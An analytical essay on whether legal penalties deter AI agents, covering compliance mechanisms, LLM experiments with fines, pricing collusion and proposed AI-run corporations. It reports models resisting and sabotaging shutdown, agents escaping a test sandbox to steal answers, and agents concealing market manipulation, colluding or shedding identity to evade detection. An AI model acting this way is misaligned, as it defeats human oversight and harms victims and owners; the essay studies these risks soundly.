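A developer could make an agent care about its own wealth, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that such an agent would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. For instance, a purchasing agent with its own bank balance might take a secret commission from a supplier. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down, which would remove one of the most important ways of controlling it.

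Nerantzi and Sartor's model avoids the conflict that worries Oliver. Their agent needs no wealth of its own, because its utility function represents its user's interests. If the agent is maximising a firm's profit, a €1 million fine on the firm reduces that profit by €1 million, so the agent can respond to the fine.

This does not answer Kolt's more general doubt. Nerantzi and Sartor assume that the agent takes financial losses into account, so their theory covers only agents that do. A company could test before deployment whether an agent gives up profitable actions when they become costly, but the result might not hold in a new situation.

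Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because human agents tend to cause harm when they are disloyal, while AI agents often do so when they are incompetent. No penalty could have prevented the illegal onion contract in Anthropic's shop, because the agent apparently did not know about the law. A list of forbidden contracts might have helped. Nerantzi and Sartor can fairly reply that they are concerned only with intentional crimes, but their proposal then leaves out some of the most common failures of the agents now running shops.

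### Hiding instead of complying

A rational agent can reduce its expected penalty by obeying the law or by making detection less likely. The probability of detection is fixed in Nerantzi and Sartor's example, but real offenders can influence it. Posner expects people who set out to take something of value to try to conceal what they are doing, and often to succeed.

Suppose the agent can also spread its orders over several accounts, which costs 1 unit and cuts the probability of detection from 20% to 5%. With a penalty of 100, hidden manipulation is worth 10 − 0.1 − 5 − 1 = 3.9. Lawful trading is still worth 2, so the agent manipulates and hides it. Without the penalty, hiding would save only 0.3 in expected loss of reputation, less than the 1 unit it costs, so the agent has a reason to hide only because of the penalty.

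Regulators could raise the penalty above 138, which would deter even hidden manipulation in this example. But a larger penalty also gives the agent a stronger incentive to improve its concealment, and a capable agent may find methods that the regulator has not considered. Penalising concealment separately would help. Existing law does this by forbidding drivers to leave the scene of an accident, a rule that Posner explains as a way to protect other rules from evasion. A regulator could penalise an agent for deleting records or using undeclared accounts, which may be easier to prove than an intention to cancel orders.

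An agent can also misjudge the risk. If the true probability of detection is 20% but the agent estimates 5%, it calculates an expected gain of 4.9 from manipulation, when the true expected result is a loss of 10.4. The agent then breaks the law at an expected loss to its owner. Such errors are likely because nobody can count the manipulations that escape detection. An agent that learns from its own record may conclude, after a long run of unpunished offences, that the risk is close to zero.

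The compliance mechanism could solve both problems by applying the full penalty to any plan that includes manipulation, regardless of the chance of detection. In the example, any penalty above 7.6 would then be enough, and one above 8 would work even if regulators never detected anything. The agent would gain nothing by hiding from the regulator and would not need to estimate the risk of detection. It might still find a manipulative plan that the mechanism failed to recognise, in which case it would be evading the deployer's software rather than the regulator's surveillance.

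This is probably the best way to build such a mechanism, but it changes the proposal considerably. The agent would respond to a number chosen by its designer, even if no regulator ever collected a fine. It would also come close to the *machina legalis*, which treats the law as a constraint.

### Is the deployer the one being deterred?

If the deployer installs the mechanism and pays the fines, Becker's theory applies to the deployer too. Suppose the penalty is 100, the chance of detection is 20%, an agent without the mechanism manipulates whenever it can, and an agent with it always trades lawfully. An agent without the mechanism would then cost the deployer an expected 10.4, while one with it would earn 2. A rational deployer would therefore install the mechanism even without a legal duty to do so.

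At 5% detection, the agent without the mechanism would earn its owner 4.9. Leaving the mechanism out would be worth an extra 2.9, so the fine for manipulation would no longer be enough to make installation worthwhile. A separate duty to install the mechanism would be most useful in this case. If inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering that it was missing, a fine above 5.8 for leaving it out would make the owner better off installing it.

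These figures are as artificial as the original example, but they illustrate a real advantage. An inspector can look for a missing mechanism before the agent has harmed anyone, without having to prove what the agent intended. Checking that the mechanism works would be harder, because a deployer could install one that rarely interferes with profitable trades.

Nerantzi and Sartor could accept most of this. Their regime would run alongside the ordinary liability of people, and they say its penalties would help define what deployers owe. But they also describe a system that deters the behaviour of machines "alone", which seems mistaken. An agent will respond to a legal penalty only if some person or company has a reason to make it do so. The exception might be an agent that reads about the law and adjusts its plans without any special mechanism. Even then, the authorities could fine it only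 if they worked out which agent acted and for whom, a difficulty that also affects proposals to let agents hold assets.

### Punishing AI under criminal law

Some scholars would make AI systems criminally liable. Gabriel Hallevy argues that if an AI system meets every element of an offence, there is no reason not to hold it liable, just as courts already convict corporations. Abbott and Sarch (2019) take this idea seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* but reject it.

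Random Darknet Shopper was a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something from an online black market for an art exhibition. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. The authorities later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

The artists had sent the program to a black market, so its purchases are unlikely to have surprised them. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys necessities for student housing. It learns from users that other websites are cheaper and that some people count more things as necessities, and it buys Ecstasy in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. This would be a hard AI crime because there would be no culpable person to convict.

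Abbott and Sarch think a coherent case can be made for punishing the AI system. Criminal law already attributes employees' states of mind to corporations, and some offences require no guilty mind. Punishment might deter future crimes and express society's condemnation. It could mean public censure, reprogramming or deactivation, or it could fall on the people and companies behind the system.

Abbott and Sarch still conclude that punishing AI is unjustified, because less disruptive measures would provide much the same benefits. Punishment would require radical legal changes and could confuse the concept of guilt. It could also hurt innocent people connected with the system, and might encourage claims that AI systems deserve legal rights. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, and wider civil liability where necessary.

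Nerantzi and Sartor avoid some of these problems because their penalties neither express blame nor treat the agent as a criminal. They disagree with Abbott and Sarch mainly about whether civil and administrative penalties can deter enough. A legislature could increase those penalties, or base them on the company's gain and the difficulty of detection, without deciding anything about the agent's intentions. Abbott and Sarch's approach therefore seems the better starting point. The most useful addition from Nerantzi and Sartor is the duty to build agents that take penalties into account.

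Nerantzi's more recent work also puts more emphasis on people. *AI Crime*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes a current project led by Nerantzi that would treat AI agents as a new category between persons and things. The agents could act intentionally without being culpable, as young children can, but unlike children they have designers who can intervene in their decision-making in advance, for example with an "AI deterrence formula" based on the economic theory of crime.

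According to the project description, the only people who could be punished are those who fail to give their agents such a mechanism or who delegate to them carelessly. In 2024 Nerantzi and Sartor left the criminal liability of such people to future research. The project, which is due to produce a book in 2027 or 2028, will need to settle how a court should judge a deployer who installed the best mechanism available, knowing that it did not work very well.

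## Do AI agents change their behaviour when they face penalties?

In experiments with imaginary money, many AI agents respond to penalties, but a weak penalty can make some of them obey a rule less often than no penalty at all. In the most detailed of these experiments, most models followed an environmental rule when the fine was large and likely, and a few followed it almost regardless of the fine. In one simulated market, penalties that reduced agents' profits also lowered prices.

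### Buying toner under an environmental rule

Okamoto and colleagues had twelve language models play a purchasing assistant at a fictional company. An employee asks the assistant which of five vendors should supply printer toner. The assistant has instructions to be careful with money, which include a note from the legal department about a state regulation. The regulation requires purchases over $1,000 to come from vendors certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

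The cheapest uncertified vendor charges $2,800, and the cheapest certified one charges $5,200. The certified vendors also have worse reviews and slower delivery, so the rule is the only reason to choose one. Without the legal note, no model chose a certified vendor in more than 8% of trials.

Different versions of the note presented the rule as a command, as information, or as something the company was free to ignore. Some versions didn't mention fines, and the others used one of the three combinations below. The models saw the likelihood of an audit only as a word, and the researchers chose the percentages for their own analysis.

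| Audit | Assumed probability | Fine | Expected fine | Cheapest uncertified toner plus expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely but possible" | 20% | $2,400 | $480 | $3,280 |
| "Possible" | 50% | $4,800 | $2,400 | $5,200 |
| "Likely" | 80% | $7,200 | $5,760 | $8,560 |

A buyer who cares only about cost should ignore the small fine. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so the buyer would be no worse off even if an audit were certain, and would clearly profit if an audit were unlikely. With the medium fine, the buyer would break even. The large fine should deter the buyer, because breaking the rule then costs $8,560 on average, compared with $5,200 for certified toner. The exact meaning of "likely" hardly matters here, because with a $7,200 fine, the expected fine exceeds the saving whenever the chance of an audit is above one in three.

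Across all combinations of wording and enforcement, compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash, a small model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The models broke the law less often than these figures suggest, because a third of the combinations described the rule as optional. When the note presented the rule as a command, nine of the twelve models complied at least 93% of the time on average, and GLM complied 77% of the time.

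### When a small fine is worse than none

Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from Google, always followed the command when the note didn't mention fines. When the note added an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, compliance fell to 34%. It recovered to 86% with the medium fine and 100% with the large one. The fall is too big to be chance, and it recurred when "requires" was replaced with "mandates" (36%) or "must use" (24%). Compliance by Google's open model Gemma 4 similarly fell from 100% to 48% and then recovered.

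Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a finding published in 2000 by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. When day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gemini may likewise have treated the rule as a duty until the note attached a penalty to breaking it, and then broke the rule because the penalty was small.

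Another explanation, more consistent with deterrence theory, is that Gemini weighed the likely penalty whether or not the instructions mentioned enforcement. An agent that reads a command with no mention of enforcement might assume that breaking it has serious consequences. The longer note would then correct that assumption by disclosing that the fine is small and audits are rare.

The experiment can't settle which explanation is right. It also can't separate the effect of the fine from that of the likelihood of an audit, which Becker's theory treats as distinct deterrents, because the two always rose together. A test of wording gives a little more evidence. If a fine works like a price, commercial words should weaken its effect. At the medium level, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the note used the word "fine" and only 28% when it used "charge". That fits the price explanation, but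 compliance was 60% for "surcharge" and 48% for "penalty", roughly the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

The effect was also not universal. Five of the twelve models still complied 100% of the time when a small fine accompanied the command, although the paper's introduction describes a substantial drop across all the models. Compliance fell in more models when the note gave the rule only as information. For example, compliance by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, fell from 93% to 40%. That comparison is weaker, though, because the version with the fine also left out a sentence about the legal department wanting staff to be aware of the regulation.

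Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions for models like Gemini. This might work for a single company, but a legislature can't keep its penalties secret, and an agent with a search tool could look them up. A more lasting lesson for the compliance mechanisms that Nerantzi and Sartor propose is that a deployer could do more harm by telling an agent about penalties than by omitting them, if the penalties are too small to outweigh the gain.

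### News of a fine

Some models complied far more often when they were told that another office had been fined. When the note gave the rule as information and mentioned the small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time and Gemini 12%. In another version, the employee added that the company's Austin office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order, and compliance rose to 92% for Grok and 80% for Gemini.

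The reaction is in the direction deterrence theory predicts, but larger than the theory can explain. Even with the Austin fine, which was twice the one in the note, certified toner would be the cheaper choice only if an audit were at least 50% likely. A fine at one office is weak evidence for raising the estimated chance of an audit from "unlikely" to 50%. The employee's remark also ended with a reminder from the legal department to keep the case in mind, which a model could interpret as an instruction.

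Part of the effect did not depend on punishment. Grok complied 60% of the time when the employee instead mentioned that the Austin office had bought certified supplies and passed an audit. A regulator that publicises its cases might therefore influence agents cheaply, provided the news reaches them while they are deciding.

### Pressure at work, and the limits of the study

Pressure from inside the company often outweighed the fine. Instructions from superiors, cost targets and deadlines all reduced compliance, and no model resisted every kind of pressure. Under some kinds, several models broke the rule almost every time, even when the large fine made breaking it more expensive than complying. An agent that does this harms its owner as well as breaking the law, and a higher fine might not deter it. Adding an instruction to obey all laws raised compliance under pressure by 7 to 76 percentage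 points, depending on the model.

The study ran 25 trials for each combination of model and conditions, so any single percentage could easily be off by ten points, though the largest changes are much bigger than that. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, which means companies can download and run them themselves. The other two were fast, cheap models rather than their developers' strongest, so the most capable agents of late 2026 may behave differently.

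All the main results also come from one purchasing scenario. Replacing toner with safety equipment such as hard hats and fire extinguishers usually changed compliance by no more than eight points, which suggests that the product isn't important, though the kind of law might be.

More importantly for deterrence, nobody imposed the fines. Each agent made a recommendation and never learned whether an audit followed. The study can therefore show whether a model takes account of a penalty it reads about, which a compliance mechanism based on written instructions would depend on, but not whether an agent behaves better after paying a fine.

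### Penalties that reduce profits

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that penalties affected the agents' behaviour. Garra placed two agents built on the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 in the simulated market that Fish and colleagues had used to study price collusion, and measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With no regulator and the prompt that emphasised protecting profits, the agents' prices averaged 0.569.

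Garra then deducted a penalty from each agent's profit in every period:

observed profit = gross profit − φ × X

Here φ is the probability of detection, which rises as prices move further above the competitive level, and X is the agent's accumulated overcharge. The design follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

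With the penalty, the agents' average fell to 0.080, and only three of seven runs ended above the competitive price, compared with all seven before. A warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market worked less well: the average fell to 0.242, and six of the seven runs ended above the competitive price.

The agents did not know about the penalty and saw only that high prices earned less than expected. Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator. This is closer to the version of Nerantzi and Sartor's compliance mechanism that subtracts the expected penalty from the agent's own calculation than to ordinary deterrence, where an offender holds back because it expects punishment.

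A competition authority could not easily copy the method. It would have to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's formulas, and act within one pricing period instead of several years later. It would also be penalising tacit collusion, which is often lawful. A company could run something similar on its own agent, but it would have little reason to, since the high prices are profitable. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the experiment used a single model and seven runs per condition.

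Other experiments suggest that instructions are a weak safeguard against collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude tacitly even when their prompts told them not to. In *Institutional AI* (2026), enforcing public rules while the agents traded curbed their tendency to divide up markets and worked better than a prohibition in their prompts. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that oversight could curb collusion among sellers built on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but urgency could keep it going.

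Even an effective penalty can shift misconduct to another practice. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company agent that tried to maximise profit at the expense of three workers, while a simulated legislature wrote laws to protect them. When the legislature closed a loophole, for instance by raising a fine, the company recalculated its risks and switched to a practice that the law did not yet cover. This is what an economically rational agent should do, so a fine can stop one practice without making the workers much better off.

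### An agent that kept offending

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) report the clearest case of an agent that ignored its punishments. They built a simulated town with ten agents that ran on the same Grok model but had different personality profiles. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. Crimes earned them points called Influence, which raised their pay.

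In the third of the four studies, any victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender received a sanction as soon as the report was proved. In half of the runs, proof depended on witnesses and succeeded about as often as police investigations do in the Australian state of New South Wales. In the other half, a signed record of every action proved every accurate report.

One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions do not change the behaviour of the agent that receives them.

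That conclusion is too broad, because Anchor was a very unusual offender. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a drawback.

Crime was also profitable. The researchers roughly calculated that an act of intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report lost the offender 210, so sanctions had to follow at least 38% of crimes to make them unprofitable. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third, and sanctions followed about 23% of Anchor's crimes. A perfectly rational agent that wanted Influence would also have kept committing crimes, so the experiment can't show that a sufficient penalty would have failed.

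The other nine agents may have responded to enforcement. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when proof was certain. The pattern was similar in an earlier study in the same town, where these agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when proof depended on witnesses and 9 when it was certain. Their prompts stated whether a reported crime "may be" or would always be proven. Only 28 reports were proven in the earlier study, so the agents were probably reacting more to this threat than to punishment itself.

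These numbers are small and come from five runs per condition, which varied widely. The researchers also designed the record-keeping technology they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the data. Still, Anchor and its neighbours used the same model, so the difference between them suggests that the goal in an agent's instructions can matter more than how the model generally responds to punishment.

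In the third study, offenders in the town committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. If companies' agents are to report one another's misconduct, they may need protection from retaliation, such as a rival's agent refusing to trade with them.

### Punishment by other players

Teo added punishment to the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. After seeing what the others gave, a player could pay one token to take three from any of them. In the human data, punishment raised average contributions in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2.

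Contributions by the Qwen 2.5 models fell slightly at all six sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. One likely reason is that three of the six models punished high contributors more than low contributors, so giving more did not protect a player from punishment. The largest model aimed its punishment at low contributors, but its contributions still fell by about half a token. Teo also relabelled the punishment as a fee, a deduction or points, and found no consistent effect.

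These models are old and small, and the software that processed their answers recorded any unreadable answer as a decision not to punish. Results from other models vary more. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one experiment in which costly punishment helped agents built on one model to keep cooperating. In another, reasoning models often avoided joining an institution that could punish them, while some models without reasoning joined and cooperated.

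### Models that play people and firms

Language models' predictions about how people behave are consistent with deterrence theory. Wang and colleagues gave models 10,000 invented personal profiles and asked how each person would act when tempted to commit theft, assault or a prostitution-related offence. The harsher the punishment a person expected, the fewer crimes the models predicted. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, predicted no crimes by people who expected serious consequences.

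Penalties deter real people less completely, so the model seems to have exaggerated a pattern from its training data. Knowing how people react to penalties might help an agent respond to a new one. But an agent that can predict a shoplifter's fear of prison may still not give up a profitable action itself.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested a choice somewhat closer to a business decision. GPT-4o and Mistral Large played AI developers that could either pay 0.5 to follow safety rules or risk a penalty of 1.5. If users bought the product either way, following the rules was the better choice whenever the chance of enforcement was above one in three. The models tended to cooperate less than game theory predicts, but the penalty never varied, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty influenced them.

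### Which models fit the theory?

The toner study allows the most direct comparison, because every model faced the same choice. These are the compliance rates of seven models when the note gave the rule as information:

| Buyer | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cost-minimiser (predicted) | 0% | 0% | Either choice | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% | 83% | 100% |
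| Gemma 4 | 32% | 0% | 52% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% | 66% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% | 83% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 19% | 19% | 48% | 46% |

Grok, Gemma, Gemini and DeepSeek behave much as the theory predicts once the note mentions a fine. They mostly break the rule when the fine is small and follow it when the fine is large. When there is no fine, they depart from the theory by sometimes paying extra to follow the rule, which a pure cost-minimiser would never do. The note's wording also matters more than the theory predicts. When the note presented the rule as a command, Grok followed it every time, whatever the fine.

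GPT-OSS and Qwen follow the rule almost regardless of penalties, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually does too. They do respond to fines, however. When the note described the rule as optional, GPT-OSS never chose a certified vendor if there was no fine, chose one 74% of the time with the small fine, and always did with the larger ones. A conscientious human buyer would behave in roughly the same way, following binding rules and weighing the costs of optional ones.

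GLM fits neither description. It often broke the rule even when doing so cost more than complying. News of the Austin fine raised its compliance only from 16% to 24%, which could be chance, while news that the Austin office had complied and passed its audit raised compliance to 62%. A good example therefore seems to have influenced GLM more than a threat did. The researchers had switched off GLM's reasoning to prevent incomplete answers, which may have made it worse at weighing costs.

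These results complicate a policy based on deterrence, because the models that respond most predictably to a large fine are also among the most likely to break a rule that regulators seldom enforce, while the models that follow rules most reliably hardly need the fine. Neither standard safety benchmarks nor developers' accounts of how they trained a model predicted how it would behave, so a company that wants to know which kind of agent it has bought will have to test it.

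## Should AI agents hold assets that the law can take away?

AI agents are hard to penalise because they own nothing and can copy themselves, merge and vanish within minutes. Two law professors and a philosopher have proposed a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run, so that courts could identify the company and seize its money. Such a company would make many of its agents' actions easier to trace and could help compensate victims. It is much less certain to make the agents behave better, and it could even protect its owners from paying for harm the agents cause.

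### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A Claude agent offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user accepts. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a network service built on a GPT model, and sends out small, cheap Qwen agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Alexa, which runs the household's devices, coordinates with them. Twenty minutes later, the Claude agent reports that the connection can be 60% better, and the user declines to read the technical details.

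Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been connecting through nearby access points, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. An unidentified AI agent got in by entering default passwords, which the FBI considers a federal crime. The Qwen agents had consulted a mapping service called MeshBoost, which says it only relayed its users' data. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the new connections. Nobody admits to running that agent, and the Qwen agents shut down months ago.

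Thin identity is a link from each action of an AI agent to a responsible human or organisation. Here it would let the FBI identify who was running the unknown Claude. Banks similarly check their customers' identities so that investigators can trace laundered money to a person. Arbel and colleagues expect people to avoid such links, because anyone who uses an agent risks liability and is safer if nobody can trace the agent to them. Hiding is also easy, since starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing someone's identity.

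Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs it because people cannot prevent everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart. The employee knows her own plans and can simply drop them, but her managers could stop her only by watching every employee constantly.

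To penalise an agent, a court has to know where that agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whatever either twin does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. A court should therefore punish only Betty for Betty's acts if the twins are indifferent to each other, but punish both if they share their goals. The same question arises with the eighteen Claudes, because if all they want is a faster connection, the others lose nothing when one is deleted.

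There is a little evidence that models distinguish between themselves and their copies. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies, but the models may again have been reacting only to a change of wording.

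Many cases need only thin identity, and some need no new system at all. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their restricted environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI had built the agents and set them the task, so Hugging Face would have known whom to sue. Anyone harmed by most of the purchasing and pricing agents that companies run today would also know whom to sue.

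### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. One or more people set it up and disclose that they own it, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record. Like other companies, an A-corp can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Whenever the A-corp pays someone or agrees a contract, the manager uses the key to attach a digital certificate, and the other party's software checks the certificate against a public registry. This takes a fraction of a second and is much like the way websites already prove their identity to browsers. A payment or contract without the certificate does not legally count as the A-corp's.

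The manager can delegate by issuing tokens, which are keys with limits. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect settings but not change them, another could spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents could only look at nearby routers and take notes. The manager can cancel a token or let it expire. If the registry also published the limits, a seller's system could reject any order that exceeded them, such as the mistaken order for 400 desks.

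If the A-corp breaks a contract or injures someone, the victim can sue it and the court can take its assets. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside her job. An A-corp could not do this, because the law would not recognise a separate agent inside it. The certificates also leave a record that links a token to the manager's key, and the key to the owners.

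This record has a gap because certificates work only when the other side checks them. A bank or seller would check, but an agent that breaks into a network doesn't have to show a certificate. The contractor's router, for example, required only a password.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian has no say in whether the AI-driven car that hits her is registered, some agents will present false credentials, and a buyer of illegal goods would rather not know who is selling them. They would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and would make businesses check agents' certificates or share the liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Either version would make unregistered agents less useful, but if one caused harm, investigators would still have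 to find out who sent it.

The legal change may be smaller than it sounds. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which members can govern through software instead of human managers. But Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors to be natural persons, so an A-corp run entirely by AI agents would need new legislation there.

### Why an A-corp might act like a single agent

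An A-corp could contain thousands of short-lived agents with different aims. Arbel and colleagues argue that it would still come to act as a single agent, without anyone outside having to count the agents or discover their goals.

The argument is that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp holds both. Paying damages reduces them, so a manager has a reason to avoid unlawful acts even if it attaches no value to the law. The manager also has a reason to be careful about sharing control. Another agent with full access could spend everything on its own project, or commit a crime for which the whole A-corp is liable, and the manager would have no legal remedy.

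Suppose one Claude agent manages an A-corp and is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul, while a second Claude agent wants to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might first let the second agent compare taxi prices, then let it book a taxi, and give it more permissions only as it proved reliable. The second agent might accept these terms because it has no money of its own. The manager would end up giving broad permissions to agents that share its goals and narrow ones to the rest. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a firm whose founders choose partners who share their vision but will hire any competent clerk.

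Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent. If two agents with full access to an A-corp had opposing goals, they would race to spend its money. The A-corp would soon be unable to pay for computing power and would stop operating. The A-corps that survived would therefore be those whose controlling agents worked towards the same goals.

Today's agents probably would not guard their resources this well. The agent that ran the shop in Anthropic's office controlled its money but gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and a second agent assigned to restrain it had similar weaknesses. Newer models manage money better, at least in simulations. But an agent that exists for ten minutes to book a taxi has little incentive to preserve the A-corp's assets for next year.

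The human owner also complicates the argument, because she can take out the profits or close the company, so the agents cannot count on keeping the assets. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner would let a productive agent spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Few businesses are likely to want this. They would not need to pay the agent if its goal were the owner's profit, as Nerantzi and Sartor assume. But a fine on an ordinary company could then deter the agent just as well, without an A-corp.

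Selection also favours A-corps that are good at surviving, and these may not be the ones that obey the law. If regulators catch few cartels, an A-corp that fixes prices discreetly may outlast an honest competitor. And when a badly organised A-corp fails, it may have no assets left to pay its victims' claims.

Pearson's essay also describes "the incidence problem", the gap between whatever makes a decision and whatever bears the consequences. When an ordinary company suffers, people with a stake in it lose money or jobs, so they try to protect it. An AI agent might instead spread its activities over many A-corps, leak its key so that a certificate no longer identifies a particular holder, or act without an A-corp to avoid detection.

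Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to limit how many are created, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Pearson replies that doing so would disrupt AT&T's operations, whereas an agent without an owner may have no internal operations to disrupt. This reply is persuasive for an agent that is mainly trying to avoid paying, but less so for one that needs customers to recognise it and trust it again.

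### Limited liability

Owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than they had invested in it. Courts could make them pay more if they had given it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners would also remain liable for their own negligence. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, and partly because making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented does not deter anyone. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime.

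Suppose an A-corp with €100,000 can make €40,000 from a scheme that has a 10% chance of causing €1 million of damage. The expected damage is €100,000, so the scheme does more harm than good. But the A-corp can lose only the €140,000 it would then hold, so its expected loss is €14,000 and its expected profit is €26,000. The threat of damages would make the scheme unprofitable only if the A-corp started with more than €360,000. Even then, an owner could divide the money among ten A-corps and put only one at risk.

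Pearson credits the economist Steven Shavell with formalising this "judgment-proof problem", in which liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can seize. A minimum capital requirement for A-corps would help, but setting it too high could push activity elsewhere. Pearson compares this with requiring American banks to hold 80% capital, which would send much of their lending to less regulated firms. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability for owners if experience showed that limited liability worked badly.

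For existing organisations, the proposal could reduce what victims can recover. A company that owes damages for what its purchasing agent did must currently pay them out of everything it owns. If it moved the agent into an A-corp with €100,000, victims could normally recover only that sum unless the company itself was at fault. Companies can already limit their exposure by putting a risky business into a subsidiary, but a legal form made for AI agents would make this more common.

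### Other ways to put money at stake

Registered IDs would be simpler. Alan Chan and co-authors proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024, and Arbel and colleagues say this approach could provide thin identity but not thick identity. If an ID identified the principal, the principal could pay victims from its own funds and the agent would need none. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, whom Pearson quotes, would have an agent present its ID whenever it acts. Service providers could refuse to deal with an agent that had no ID, much as maritime law presumes that a ship without a nationality is unlawful. For a company with ample assets, IDs would provide most of what an A-corp offers without capping what victims can recover.

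Another option comes from the Roman law of slavery. A slave could manage a fund, the *peculium*, that legally belonged to the master, and people who traded with the slave could usually recover from the master only up to the fund's value. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version for robots. A company might, for example, set aside €50,000 for its purchasing agent and tell suppliers that its liability stops there. Suppliers could decide whether that was enough before dealing with the agent, but a stranger harmed by the agent would not have had that choice. Roman law removed the cap if the master had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of a business. By the same logic, a company that appointed an agent to run its purchasing department should pay in full.

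Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes letting agents hold money in their own cryptocurrency wallets, independently of any human. An agent that hired another would deposit the payment with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that would release the money once the hired agent submitted proof that it had done the work. New agents have no assets to offer as security, so Xu suggests that they stake their reputation, a score based on past work that would fall if they defaulted.

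This could work for small jobs whose results a program can check. It would do little about price-fixing, because a smart contract checks only its own transaction, and the victims are not parties to it. An agent with a ruined reputation could also create a new identity at almost no cost, although it would have to rebuild its score. Xu's agents have identities that need not lead to any human, so the system would make thin identity harder to achieve.

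### Agents without owners

A-corps, IDs and the *peculium* all assume that somebody owns or controls the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Pearson calls such agents "untethered", a term that also covers agents whose only owner is an empty shell company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows something similar, because a person could form a limited liability company, put an autonomous system in control of it and then withdraw as a member. Other scholars dispute this.

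Leibo and colleagues suggest a solution from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. The court doesn't have to believe that the ship is conscious to do this. Leibo and colleagues see legal personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so the law could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it the right to vote.

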